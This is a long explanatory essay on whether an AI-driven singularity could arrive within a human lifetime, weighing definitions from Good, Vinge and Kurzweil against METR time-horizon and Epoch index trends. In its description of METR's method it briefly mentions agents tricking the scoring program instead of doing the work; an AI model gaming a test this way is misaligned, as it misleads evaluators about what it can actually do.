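# Is human-level AI close enough for a singularity within a human lifetime?

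## What the question asks: Greene's remark, the singularity and the length of a lifetime

The technological singularity is a hypothetical point at which artificial intelligence (AI) makes progress so fast that people can no longer foresee its results or keep up with them. Most versions of the idea assume that a machine good enough at designing machines could design one better than itself, which could then do the same. Researchers disagree about whether the singularity is possible and when it might come.

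At the Code Enterprise conference in San Francisco on 15 November 2016, Diane Greene, then head of Google's cloud business, was asked to rate how close the industry was to the singularity on a scale from one to ten. She gave no number. According to TechCentral.ie's *AI beating humans?* (2016), she answered that "the singularity I don't see it in my sentient lifetime". She gave no examples, but her reason was that there is "a lot that machine learning doesn't do that humans can do" very well.

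Greene spoke as an industry insider. Hours earlier, Google had announced that Fei-Fei Li, who had directed AI research at Stanford, and Jia Li, who had led research at Snap, would join her division. In the same answer, Greene granted that nobody had expected some of the recent advances to come so quickly. That concession weakens her forecast a little, because someone already surprised by the pace of a field has good reason to put wide margins on a date decades away.

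Two later accounts of Greene's remarks on AI do not show her returning to the question of dates. *From Sailboats to Startups* (Hackford, 2017) summarises a July 2017 talk at the Computer History Museum, where she was excited about an AI revolution and worried that careless developers would build their own unconscious biases into the technology. A year later she told a dinner audience that technology was moving faster than regulators could, and that people fear AI because it can do things that are human-like (*Google's Diane Greene Says Tech Companies Need to Set Boundaries for Using A.I.*, Fortune, 2018).

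It is also somewhat unclear what she was denying. TechCentral.ie explained the singularity as the moment when machine intelligence goes beyond that of humans, and International Business Times, which carried the same quotation, explained it in much the same way. Greene's reason fits that reading, since she listed things people still do better than machines. But the writers who made the word famous meant something more than machines overtaking people, and they did not all mean the same thing.

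### Three meanings of "singularity"

The word "singularity" entered the discussion through the mathematician John von Neumann. His colleague Stanislaw Ulam recalled a conversation with him in the 1950s about ever faster technological change, which seemed to be approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race". In Ulam's account, von Neumann did not tie this to thinking machines.

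In 1965 the statistician I. J. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one able to "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". He argued that because designing machines is one of those activities, an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can. The result would be an "intelligence explosion" that left human intelligence far behind. People would never need to invent anything again, provided the machine was docile enough to tell them how to control it. The mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge (1993) quotes almost all of Good's argument in *The Coming Technological Singularity*.

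Good's argument doesn't require a machine as capable as the one he defines. A machine that surpassed people only at designing AI could start the process. But a machine's ability to improve its own design doesn't guarantee that each improvement will be as large as the last or arrive as soon. If the difficulty of finding better designs grows faster than the machines' ability to find them, the explosion will peter out. Good thought it more likely than not that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine before 2000.

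Vinge adopted Good's mechanism and argued that once greater-than-human intelligence drives progress, people can no longer predict what comes next. He called the singularity "a point where our models must be discarded and a new reality rules". He considered the superhuman mind essential, since fast progress without it would bring only "a glut of technical riches, never properly absorbed". He listed four ways such a mind could arise: an AI, a large computer network that "wakes up" together with its users, a very close link between a person and a machine, and a biological improvement of the human brain. He thought that amplifying human intelligence might prove much easier than building an artificial one.

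Vinge also distinguished two kinds of superhuman ability. A "weakly" superhuman mind is no better than a human one but much faster, while a "strongly" superhuman mind would have thoughts that a person could not reach with any amount of extra time. He doubted, for example, that running a dog's mind at enormous speed for a thousand years of dog time would produce any human insight. The distinction matters for forecasting because engineers can already increase speed by adding computer hardware, but nobody knows how to measure the distance to the stronger kind.

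In *The Six Epochs*, the opening chapter of *The Singularity Is Near*, Ray Kurzweil (2005) describes the singularity as a period in which technology changes so fast and so deeply that human life is "irreversibly transformed". He attributes this to a long-run acceleration that he traces back through human history and biological evolution, and he expects people to merge with their machines as a result. He estimates that the rate of fundamental technical change doubles every decade, which would give the twenty-first century about twenty thousand years of progress at the pace of the year 2000.

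Kurzweil distinguishes his singularity from the mathematical kind more carefully than many of his readers do. In mathematics, a singularity is a point where a quantity grows beyond any limit. His example is the function y = 1/x. If x is the number of years left before some date, y is 0.1 with ten years left, 1 with one year left, and roughly 100 with about four days left. On the date itself, y has no value. A growth curve of this kind reaches infinity at a finite date, but nothing real becomes infinite, so the model behind it must fail before that date. Kurzweil's own curve is exponential, meaning that it multiplies by a fixed factor in each equal stretch of time, and it always stays finite. To people without enhanced brains, the changes merely look like a rupture in history.

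An exponential curve has no "knee", the point where Kurzweil says slow growth turns explosive. Rescaling the vertical axis moves the apparent knee to a different year. Whether growth is "nearly vertical" therefore depends on a standard from outside the curve, and the natural one is how much change people and their institutions can absorb.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, objected in 2007 that the three accounts contradict each other. Kurzweil extends present trends past the arrival of superhuman machines, whereas Good expected those machines to break the trend and Vinge held that nobody could predict what would happen after they arrived. Good's account describes only an explosion of machine intelligence and leaves open what happens to society, while Kurzweil's describes a transformation of society that doesn't require a sudden jump in machine intelligence.

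Some recent uses of the word are looser still. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, whose June 2026 conversation at Stanford is described in McDowell (2026), has said that humanity is "in the foothills of the singularity". Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, went further in July 2026, saying that "we are now in the singularity", though he described it as one long exponential with no decisive tipping point. If the word means only that, the singularity has already begun, and there is no need to ask whether it will happen within a lifetime.

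The definition at the head of this section is stricter. It combines Vinge's loss of foresight with Kurzweil's yardstick of what people can keep up with, and it specifies AI as the cause. Under this definition, Good's intelligence explosion, a rapid rise in AI capability from AI systems building better AI systems, is one way of reaching the singularity rather than the singularity itself. An explosion could begin and end inside a few laboratories while hospitals, farms and courts went on much as before.

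### How people build AI now, and what an agent is

Good wrote about "designing machines" when a computer filled a room and engineers specified everything it did. That work is different today, which affects what it would take for AI to do it.

The leading systems are large language models. Such a model is a neural network, a mathematical function whose behaviour depends on billions or even trillions of adjustable numbers called weights. Engineers start with random weights and an enormous collection of text. The network receives a passage and assigns a probability to every possible next word or piece of a word. An algorithm then adjusts each weight slightly to make the word that actually followed more probable. After trillions of such corrections, the network predicts text well. To do so, it has had to learn grammar, facts, programming languages and a fair amount of reasoning.

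Developers then train the model further on examples of good answers and adjust it towards answers that human or automated judges prefer. They also use reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task many times, a program scores each attempt, and the algorithm strengthens whatever led to the high scores. This works best when results are easy to check, as with mathematics problems that have known answers or software that can be tested. Many models now write long chains of intermediate reasoning before they answer, and reinforcement learning has made those chains much more useful.

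All of this uses compute, the amount of calculation used to train, run or experiment on a model. Once training ends, the weights usually stay fixed. A model can use what is in the conversation or in notes it has saved to a file, but its work does not by itself change the weights.

An AI agent is a model run in a loop. A person gives it a goal, and the model produces an action, such as a command to search the web, edit a file or run a program. Ordinary software carries out the command and returns the result as text, which the model uses to produce its next action. The loop continues until the task is finished, the model stops or the budget runs out. Developers can run many agents side by side, with some splitting up the work and others checking it.

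In 2016, when Greene gave her answer, engineers mostly trained a separate system for each job, such as labeling photographs or translating. A single present-day model can do both and also write software. This matters for Good's argument because AI research is now largely computer work. Researchers choose the data, write the training code, run experiments, read the results and decide what to try next. Agents can attempt each of those steps. To improve on itself, a machine would only have to do this work well when building its successor, without rewriting its own weights. The experiments would still take compute and time, even if an AI designed them.

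### Milestones that people confuse

Forecasts about AI use several different finishing lines, and headlines often treat them as one. Three of them matter most.

Human-level machine intelligence, the milestone in the large surveys of AI experts, means AI that can do every task at least as well as human workers. This is a demanding standard because it covers plumbing and nursing as well as accountancy. Even if AI could write excellent legal briefs, the milestone would not be reached until a robot could reliably rewire an old house, which could take years longer.

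A superhuman AI researcher is much narrower. It is an AI so good at AI research that a company that had to choose between it and its best human researchers working without AI would keep the AI. A tool that triples the speed at which researchers write code can still fail this test, because it may be worthless without somebody to decide which code to write.

Top-expert-dominating AI is at least as good as the top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. This standard is stricter than human-level machine intelligence in that the AI must match the best surgeon's judgement, not just an average worker's, but looser in that it excludes physical tasks such as performing the surgery.

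So a predicted date for one of these milestones doesn't apply to the others, and their order isn't fully settled. A company might have a superhuman AI researcher while its models still negotiated badly or misread a patient's history. AI might surpass experts' thinking in every discipline and still fall short of human-level machine intelligence because it lacked good robots. Two forecasters may agree entirely about what machines will be able to do in 2030 even if one expects "human-level AI" in a few years and the other expects it in a few decades. Kurzweil predicts human-level AI in 2029 and the singularity in 2045.

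The milestones also differ from the singularity because each describes what a machine can do, possibly at great expense and in one company's data centre, whereas the singularity concerns what happens to everybody else.

### Splitting the wait into stages

The milestones suggest a way to divide up the waiting time. Call the research stage the time from now until a superhuman AI researcher exists. The expertise stage runs from there to top-expert-dominating AI, and the world stage from there until progress outruns people's ability to foresee it or keep up. For someone with L years left to live, the singularity comes in time if

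research stage + expertise stage + world stage ≤ L.

Different evidence bears on each stage. Measurements of what current models can do and how quickly they are improving are mostly evidence about the research stage. The length of the expertise stage depends on whether AI that does AI research produces better AI at an increasing pace, as Good assumed. The world stage depends on matters outside the laboratory, such as how long it takes to build factories and power stations, run medical trials and change laws.

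Much of the disagreement between famous forecasters is about which stages are short. Vinge thought that more intelligent machines would follow shortly after machines matched people, and he discussed what the world might look like a month or two later, or a day or two. He therefore placed almost the whole wait in the research stage. Kurzweil's dates leave sixteen years between human-level AI and the singularity. Someone who accepts Vinge's view can take rapid progress in AI as a sign that the singularity is near, but on Kurzweil's view the same progress still leaves many years to go. For people who are already old, those years determine whether they live to see it.

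Suppose, for illustration, that the research stage takes five years and the expertise stage three. A person with 15 years left to live would then have seven for the world stage, and a newborn would have more than seventy. The chance of finishing in time also shrinks with each stage. If the research stage had a 70% chance of finishing in time, and each later stage had a 70% chance given that the ones before it had, the chance of all three would be 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7, or about 34%. A forecaster can therefore be fairly confident about each stage and still expect that the three won't all finish in time.

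The division is a simplification. AI will change parts of the economy well before it surpasses every expert, so the world stage can begin early and overlap with the others. The delays may also be linked, since a shortage of computer chips would lengthen all three stages. And any stage might never end. Vinge described a future in which nobody manages to automate the hardest design work, hardware stops improving, and the world enjoys a golden age without a singularity.

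### How long is a lifetime?

Greene was 61 in 2016. According to US life tables, the official statistics on life expectancy, a woman of that age could expect to live about 24 more years. Her remark therefore amounted to a forecast that the singularity would not come before about 2040. She is now 71 and can expect to live roughly 15 more years, which gives nearly the same date. A 40-year-old or a child born this year can expect many more years than she can.

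| Person | Age at the end of 2026 | Average years left (US) | Horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diane Greene, born in 1955 | 71 | about 15 | about 2041 |
| A 40-year-old | 40 | about 40 | about 2066 |
| A child born in 2026 | 0 | about 80 | about 2106 |

These are averages, and about half of all people outlive the average for their age. Prosperous Americans also tend to live longer than others, so 15 years may well be too few for Greene. But she spoke of her *sentient* lifetime. If she meant the years in which her mind would be clear enough to notice the event, that period is somewhat shorter than the table's figure.

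The child's figure is the least certain of the three. An ordinary life table assumes that one recent year's death rates will hold for the rest of a person's life, which for a child means about eighty years. Statisticians who allow for falling death rates add several years for an American newborn. Worldwide, though, life expectancy at birth is only about 73.

Counting any effect of the singularity on the length of life would be circular. Kurzweil expects people to be able to live as long as they want after it, while Vinge considered the physical extinction of humanity one possible result. The horizons of 15, 40 and 80 years leave out both possibilities and measure how long each person could wait for the singularity if AI did not change how people die.

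An event is "plausible" if its probability is too large to dismiss, even if it is less likely than not. For example, a one-in-ten chance that a house will flood is enough to change what a careful buyer pays for it. Greene may have meant that the singularity would probably not come while she was alive to see it. She could be right about that and it could still be plausible by 2041. Or she may have meant that nobody needed to take the possibility seriously on that timescale. That would put the chance close to zero, and a list of things that machines could not yet do in 2016 is weak evidence for such a low estimate.

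## How fast AI capabilities are growing, and how fast they would need to grow

Whether Greene was right depends more on how quickly machines have been gaining abilities than on what they could not do in 2016. Researchers track this speed mainly in two ways. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures a model's abilities in hours of human work, and the research institute Epoch AI puts the results of many tests on one scale. Both measures are mostly relevant to the research stage, the wait for a superhuman AI researcher, because their tests focus heavily on software, mathematics and machine learning.

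### How METR measures a time horizon

METR introduced the time horizon in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes with a given success rate, usually 50%. A task's length is the number of hours a skilled person would need to do it.

METR starts with a collection of tasks, 170 in the original study and 228 in the version it released in January 2026. Most come from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Each is self-contained, and a program can check the result. METR pays professionals with about five years of relevant experience on average to do the tasks as fast as they can, using the same instructions and tools as the AI. It then takes the geometric mean of the successful times for each task, which gives one very slow attempt less weight than an ordinary average would. If one person needs an hour and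 another needs four, the task counts as two hours long instead of two and a half.

Next, METR runs the model as an agent on every task, six times each, and looks for runs in which the agent tricked the scoring program instead of doing the work. Models usually succeed on short tasks and fail on long ones, so METR fits a falling curve to the results:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here, t is the time a person needs for the task, h is the model's time horizon, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, t/h is 1 and the chance of success is one half. METR reads the time horizon off the curve at that point.

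The hours in an AI agent's time horizon measure how hard a task is by how long it takes a person, not how long the agent works. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. An agent's success rate also varies between tasks of similar length, so a two-hour horizon doesn't imply a 50% chance on every two-hour task. OpenAI's GPT-5 had a time horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. Of the tasks that take a person between an hour and a half and three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

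A task also counts as long only if it can't be split into independent shorter ones. A thousand separate one-hour mathematics problems still count as one-hour tasks, because a thousand people could each do one. Finding the fault in a complicated program can be a single long task, because each step depends on the result of the last.

### From fifty minutes to a working week

When METR published its study in March 2025, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet was among the best models, with a time horizon of about 50 minutes. Time horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019. METR calculated that if the trend also held for real software work, AI would be able to do many month-long software tasks within five years.

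Growth has sped up since then. *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (ryan_greenblatt, 2025) put the doubling time at about 210 days over the long run, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in the first part of 2025. Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026), in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, used a doubling time of 5.5 months until early 2026, when Kokotajlo cut his estimate to 4 months and Lifland cut his to 4.5. METR's figures from November 2026, reported by The Information and cited in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), put the doubling time at roughly 3.6 months and the time horizon of the strongest models, such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, at about one working week. The time horizon grows about 3.3-fold each year if it doubles every seven months, and tenfold if it doubles every 3.6 months.

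The end points roughly agree with the faster rate. The increase from 50 minutes in February 2025 to 40 hours in September 2026 is a factor of 48, or 5.6 doublings in 19 months, which is one every 3.4 months. If the seven-month trend had continued, the best model of September 2026 would have managed about five and a half hours. METR changed its tasks in between, so the comparison is loose, but the change would have to skew the results heavily to account for a sevenfold difference.

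The pace has surprised people who follow AI professionally. In January 2026, the forecaster Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, guessed that the longest time horizon at the end of the year would be 24 hours, with a one-in-five chance that it would exceed about 40 hours. Within weeks, METR estimated a time horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, up from the previous record of about five. In March, Cotra wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) that her forecast already felt much too conservative.

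Some of the earlier acceleration may come from the way METR measures difficulty. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) re-analysed 228 tasks and 26 models and found that tasks hardly get harder for AI as the time they take humans rises from 2 to 30 minutes. Raising a model's time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. The best models' time horizons passed through this easier range between 2023 and early 2025, so growth in those years probably looks faster than it was. This can't explain the continued fast growth above 30 minutes, where difficulty for AI rises steadily with each doubling of human time.

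The doubling time is also less sensitive than the time horizons to errors in METR's estimates of how long tasks take humans. METR treats these estimates as exact, although they often rest on a few attempts or a guess. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for that uncertainty in several ways, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% each time. A systematic error in the estimates, however, could shift every time horizon by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. One possible bias that remains untested is that METR happened to give its harder tasks to stronger professionals, which would make long tasks look shorter than they are and the doubling time wrong.

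### METR is running out of hard tasks

In May 2026, METR estimated that an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had a time horizon of at least 16 hours, with an uncertainty interval of 8.5 to 55 hours. It warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its tasks.

METR can locate the point where the curve crosses 50% well when a model does well on short tasks and badly on long ones. If the model also solves most of the longest tasks, that point lies beyond the data, and its estimated position depends on a handful of results. This is why the interval for Claude Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. METR (2026) had added harder tasks in January, bringing the number that take a person eight hours or more to 31, but it had measured human times for only five of them. To time a month-long task properly, METR would have to pay several professionals for a month each, and some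 of them would fail.

The November 2026 capability update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), adds much longer tasks and some open-ended ones that people have to mark. The times given for humans to complete tasks in the new collection are mostly estimates, as Faisal notes, so the working-week figure for GPT-6 Astra depends largely on someone's judgement of how long a job would take.

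That weakness matters less when the question is about a human lifetime. If METR's estimates for long tasks were all double the true values, the best models would be one doubling behind METR's estimates. At the current rate, they would catch up in under four months.

### Many tests on one scale

Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* combines many benchmarks, which are standard sets of questions or tasks, into a single score for each model. It doesn't use the time humans take to complete tasks. A plain average of percentages would be misleading, because a model that scores 20% on a hard test can be more capable than one that scores 60% on an easy test, and few models have taken every test.

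Epoch instead uses item response theory, a statistical method that exam boards use to compare pupils who sat different papers. It assigns a capability to every model and a difficulty to every benchmark, choosing the values that best reproduce the known results. A model whose capability matches a benchmark's difficulty should get about half marks on it. Epoch can compare two models that have never taken the same test, provided other models link the tests they did take. *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* (Barry, 2026) describes a newer version of the calculation with better-justified margins of error.

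The units are arbitrary. When Epoch launched the index in 2025, it fixed Claude 3.5 Sonnet (released in June 2024) at 130 and GPT-5 (August 2025) at 150. In November 2026 Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) write in *The Epoch Brief* that this is higher than the trend for reasoning models before GPT-6 Astra would have predicted. Taken at face value, the scores rose by about 1.5 points a month between the first two models and 1.6 a month since. A steady rise in points is compatible with exponential growth in time horizons, because each extra point goes with a roughly constant percentage increase in the time horizon.

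The index measures only what its benchmarks test, though, and a benchmark needs questions with answers somebody can score. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, gave tasks from Epoch's daily work to six models, including the two at the top of the index. None met the standard Epoch expects of an employee.

### Mathematics since 2025

Greene gave no examples of what machines could not do. Research mathematics would have been a safe example in 2016 and was still a fairly safe one in the summer of 2025.

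FrontierMath is Epoch's benchmark of hard, original math problems, and Tier 4 is its most difficult part. When Epoch launched the tier in July 2025, the best model solved about 5% of it. *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (QbitAI, 2026) reports that 14 months later, in September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a revised version, solving the last problem that no AI had solved before, and that Epoch declared the tier saturated.

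Those problems had answers their writers already knew, but in the autumn of 2026 AI also settled questions that nobody had answered. On 8 September OpenAI published a computer-checked solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium Prize problems. It shows that the equations of fluid flow can produce infinite speeds under a smooth outside force. About 10,000 agents found it in 88 hours, as Live Science (2026) reported in *"Why would you ruin your career?"*, although the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster disputes the credit. In October OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus. The result also settles, in every dimension, the Kakeya conjecture about how little room it takes to turn a needle. Human mathematicians had proved the three-dimensional case only the year before.

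These are the best results from many attempts. In October OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts with solutions or progress on 372 problems. *New Math from OpenAI* (Mowshowitz 2026) reports that the company had given its model about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt each, so the model solved or made progress on about 9% of them. That rate is extraordinary for open problems, but it is much lower than someone who had heard only about Navier–Stokes would guess. *The Epoch Brief* (Stewart 2026) reports that AI also has a growing part in more ordinary mathematics papers.

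Such results are hard to fit into METR's scheme. Nobody can say how long a skilled person needs for a proof that no person had found. Running 10,000 agents for 88 hours amounts to up to 880,000 agent-hours, or about a century of continuous running by one agent. But if the agents could divide the search among themselves, METR would not count it as a single century-long task. The proof therefore shows that a large team of agents can finish a project far beyond what METR credits to one of them, but not that any one model has an enormous time horizon.

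### The required rate

To turn a growth rate into a date, a forecaster has to choose a threshold. One natural choice is a time horizon of a working year, about 2,000 hours. Kokotajlo and colleagues use a similar threshold for the point at which an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for their work. Kokotajlo's median guess was that reaching this point would take an 80% time horizon of three years, but Claude Opus 4.6 impressed him enough that he lowered it to one year.

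A time horizon of 40 hours has to grow fiftyfold, or double about 5.6 times, to reach 2,000 hours. That takes 1.7 years if it doubles every 3.6 months, and 3.3 years at the older rate of every seven months. Claude Mythos Preview's time horizon of 16 hours, which METR measured more directly, has to double seven times, which takes about two years at the fast rate and four at the slow one.

For a question about lifetimes, it is more useful to calculate the slowest growth that would still reach a working year in time. The longest doubling time that would be fast enough is the number of years available divided by the number of doublings needed.

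| Years available | Slowest doubling time, from 40 hours | Slowest doubling time, from 16 hours |
|---|---|---|
| 15 (Greene) | 2.7 years | 2.2 years |
| 40 (a 40-year-old) | 7.1 years | 5.7 years |
| 80 (a newborn) | 14.2 years | 11.5 years |

The best models would miss the 2,000-hour mark in Greene's lifetime only if their average doubling time rose from 3.6 months to more than 2.7 years. That is about nine times the current doubling time and more than four times the average from 2019 to 2025. The models could still reach the mark in a newborn's lifetime even if the average doubling time were longer than the time since Greene made her remark.

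Over a human lifetime, it hardly matters whether time horizons double every four months or every seven, although forecasters argue about it a great deal. This part of the evidence supports Greene only if the trend breaks, or if an AI that can do METR tasks that take a person a working year is still far short of human level. For a singularity to happen within a lifetime, the expertise and world stages would also have to fit into the remaining years.

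### Success at 50%, 80% and 99%

An employee who finished only half of their assignments would soon lose the job. Some work is not worth automating unless the AI is far more than 80% reliable. In a note that METR (2026) published in January, one of the original study's main authors put the figure at 98% or more for tasks where failure is damaging and hard to spot.

In the original study, the 80% time horizon was roughly a fifth of the 50% one. At that ratio, a model with a 50% horizon of 40 hours would have an 80% horizon of 8 hours. Getting from 8 hours to 2,000 takes about eight doublings, compared with 5.6 from 40 hours. The extra doublings would add about eight months at the fast rate.

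The curve also gives a rough estimate of time horizons at higher reliability. If the 80% time horizon is a fifth of the 50% one, β is about 0.86 and the 99% time horizon is about 1/200 of the 50% one. The model that completes tasks of a working week half the time would complete only 12-minute tasks 99% of the time. Its 99% time horizon would have to double about 13 times to reach a working year, which would take four years at 3.6 months per doubling and almost eight at seven months.

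Nobody has measured that last figure. METR doesn't report 99% time horizons, because it would need about 300 very different tasks in each range of task lengths, and almost none of them could be faulty. If 2% of the tasks were impossible because of mistakes in their instructions, a perfect model would score 98% and its measured 99% time horizon would be zero.

The factor of five isn't fixed either. METR's first figures for Claude Opus 4.6, which it later corrected, were 14.5 hours at 50% success and about one hour at 80%, a factor of nearly 14. Part of that gap may be an artefact of fitting a curve with only two adjustable numbers. If a model starts to solve some very long tasks, the fitted curve gets flatter, and the 80% figure can drop even if the model is no less reliable on short tasks. METR expects time horizons at higher reliability to follow a similar trend, since those at 50% and 80%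 have done so. That is reasonable but still a guess, and employers care most about performance at high reliability.

### Tidy tasks and real work

A larger difficulty is that METR's tasks are unusually tidy. The newsletter Understanding AI points out that tasks in a real workplace are often connected to one another and require dealing with other people, and that sometimes it isn't clear what needs doing.

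METR scored its original tasks for this kind of messiness, and models did worse on the messier ones. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* argues that the headline result should have been that no model at the time succeeded on more than 30% of the messier half. This is a fair criticism of how capable the models were, but it is less relevant to how fast they were improving, because METR found similar rates of improvement on both halves. The models tested also date from early 2025 or before.

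In November 2026, OpenAI published better evidence in *Research acceleration* (2026), which gives figures on the work its own researchers hand to agents. The agents finished 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, according to Udinmwen (2026) in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*. They succeeded on 79% of jobs that involved checking a training run, but failed on 75% of complex coding tasks in inference, the software that runs a finished model. If 46% is typical of work that long, the 50% time horizon inside OpenAI is two or three hours, compared with a week on METR's tasks.

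In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the writer and investor Ramez Naam (2026) compared OpenAI's and Google's internal time horizons with METR's scale, at 80% success. He did this by converting the same models' scores on Epoch's index into METR time horizons. The converted time horizons were 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's. OpenAI's time horizon on its real work was about 16 minutes, compared with almost nine hours on METR's scale.

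The true gap may be smaller, for several reasons. Researchers may hand over harder work as the agents improve, which would hold down the success rate. Some of the assigned tasks may also be impossible, an objection Naam himself addresses. If more than a fifth of them were, no agent could reach 80%. Neither company's figures cover Anthropic, which may be ahead.

Suppose the gap is real all the same. The calculation from the last section then has a much lower starting point:

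| Starting point in late 2026 | Doublings to 2,000 hours | At 3.6 months each | At 7 months each | Slowest doubling time for 15 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 hours (METR's tasks, 50% success) | 5.6 | 1.7 years | 3.3 years | 32 months |
| 8 hours (METR's tasks, 80%) | 8.0 | 2.4 years | 4.6 years | 23 months |
| 2 hours (OpenAI's own work, 50%) | 10.0 | 3.0 years | 5.8 years | 18 months |
| 16 minutes (OpenAI's own work, 80%) | 12.9 | 3.9 years | 7.5 years | 14 months |

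Because growth is exponential, starting 150 times lower adds only about seven doublings. Even in the last row, at the older, slower rate, Greene would have about half of her remaining years left.

But the table assumes that the time horizon on real work doubles as quickly as the one on METR's tasks, and Naam's more serious claim is that it doubles more slowly. He finds that OpenAI's internal time horizon grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than extrapolations of METR's chart implied, so that the gap roughly tripled. Four months of data from one company can't establish a trend, but if the pattern continued, the two middle columns would be much too optimistic, and the important question would be whether the doubling time on real work is above or below 14 months.

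### Is a year-long time horizon human level?

A model with a time horizon of 2,000 hours on METR's tasks would be an extremely capable programmer, but it is less clear what else it could do. METR's January note gives the example of a three-year time horizon. This could mean that an AI can replace a person on a three-year project if a manager gives it the usual feedback, or that it can do the person's job with no help. METR can't tell which, because none of its tasks involved interacting with a person, while most projects that last for months depend on working with others.

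The people METR timed were also unfamiliar with the projects. A new hire or an outside contractor could do a two-hour task in two hours, but somebody who knows the project might need far less time. A model with a given time horizon is therefore less useful to a company whose staff already know its code. Length may also not be the right measure of difficulty in every field. When OpenAI tested models on paid freelance programming jobs, the price of a job, which should reflect the hours involved, did not predict whether the model succeeded. On the Remote Labor Index, which covers many kinds of freelance projects, the best models still fail more than half the time.

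Research also takes judgement, and the November update has the most direct evidence on this. METR asked models to design new evaluations for its own researchers to use, and its staff considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. A superhuman AI researcher would have to be good at this kind of work, such as choosing which question to study next. The best model in the test, Claude Opus 5.5, reached a level that METR calls "borderline above the bar", whereas every model had been clearly below it a year earlier. The models are improving at these tasks too, but there are too few tasks to fit a doubling time.

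Human-level machine intelligence is further off, since it covers every task. According to the same January note, time horizons for using a computer by looking at the screen are 40 to 100 times shorter than those for software. If both grow at the same rate, as METR's exploratory work suggests, a 100-fold difference is a lag of less than seven doublings, or two to four years. Physical work may well lag by more.

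However, a company may not need an AI with a year-long time horizon. Managers routinely break a year's work into pieces that take a week or a day, and 10,000 agents solved the Navier–Stokes problem, which suggests that software can do some of this dividing too. How far this works depends on how much of research can be split into parts that can be done separately, and how much is like tracking down a fault, where each step depends on the last.

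### Can the trend last?

METR fits an exponential to its data because a straight line and a hyperbola, the shape of Kurzweil's mathematical singularity, both fitted worse for models from 2019 to early 2025. The straight line rose too slowly. METR rejects an S-shaped curve, which eventually flattens out, because its early part looks just like an exponential, so until growth slows, tiny changes in the data shift the predicted ceiling enormously. The data therefore show no ceiling, but one may still exist.

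There is an argument that AI time horizons must eventually grow faster than exponentially. An AI that could do any intellectual job, however long, would have an infinite time horizon, and doubling at a steady rate never reaches infinity. Unlike most quantities, a time horizon can be infinite, because this only means that success never falls below 50% as tasks get longer. If each doubling took 10% less time than the one before, starting from 3.6 months, infinitely many doublings would fit into three years. But nobody knows the actual percentage. In the AI Futures Project's forecasting model, which Kokotajlo and colleagues maintain, changing this one assumption moves the predicted automation of coding from 2028 to 2050.

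AI progress could slow from its recent pace. Developers got some of the recent acceleration from expanding reinforcement learning, which they could do quickly only while it used a small share of their compute. Limits on total compute may also slow progress later. But METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) suggests that AI progress at Anthropic may be running at about twice its earlier pace, largely because AI now helps with the research.

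A gradual slowdown threatens the forecast more than a slow but steady rate does. Suppose each doubling takes 20% longer than the last, with the first again taking 3.6 months. Starting from METR's figure of a working week, the best models would still reach a working year in 2.7 years, only one year later than without the slowdown. Starting from 16 minutes, the figure for 80% success on OpenAI's own work, they would take about 14 years instead of less than four, which is nearly all the time Greene has left.

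## What machines still do badly

Diane Greene did not specify the "lot" that machines could not do in 2016, but a researcher at the time could easily have listed common sense, learning from a few examples, conversation, reasoning, and skilled use of the hands.

Machines overcame their weakness in common sense early, at least as researchers then tested it. A contest in July 2016 asked programs to work out what "it" referred to in sentences such as "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it's too big". The best entry got 58% right, when guessing would have got about 45%. By 2019 language models scored about 90%, close to the human score.

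Machines still need far more data than people do to learn language. A language model trains on trillions of words, while a thirteen-year-old has heard perhaps a hundred million. Once trained, though, language models since GPT-3 in 2020 have been able to pick up a new task from two or three examples in the user's request, whereas an image classifier of 2016 typically needed about a thousand labelled photographs of each kind of object.

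In March 2016 Microsoft withdrew its chatbot Tay within a day because users got it to repeat racist abuse. In 2025 Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen of the University of California, San Diego, had judges chat by text with a person and a language model for five minutes. When the researchers told OpenAI's GPT-4.5 to play a character, the judges took it for the human 73% of the time.

Reasoning remained a weakness the longest of the four. Williams (2026) points out in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct* that in 2022 a group of superforecasters, people with strong forecasting records, gave AI a 2.3% chance of achieving a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. AI achieved one in July 2025.

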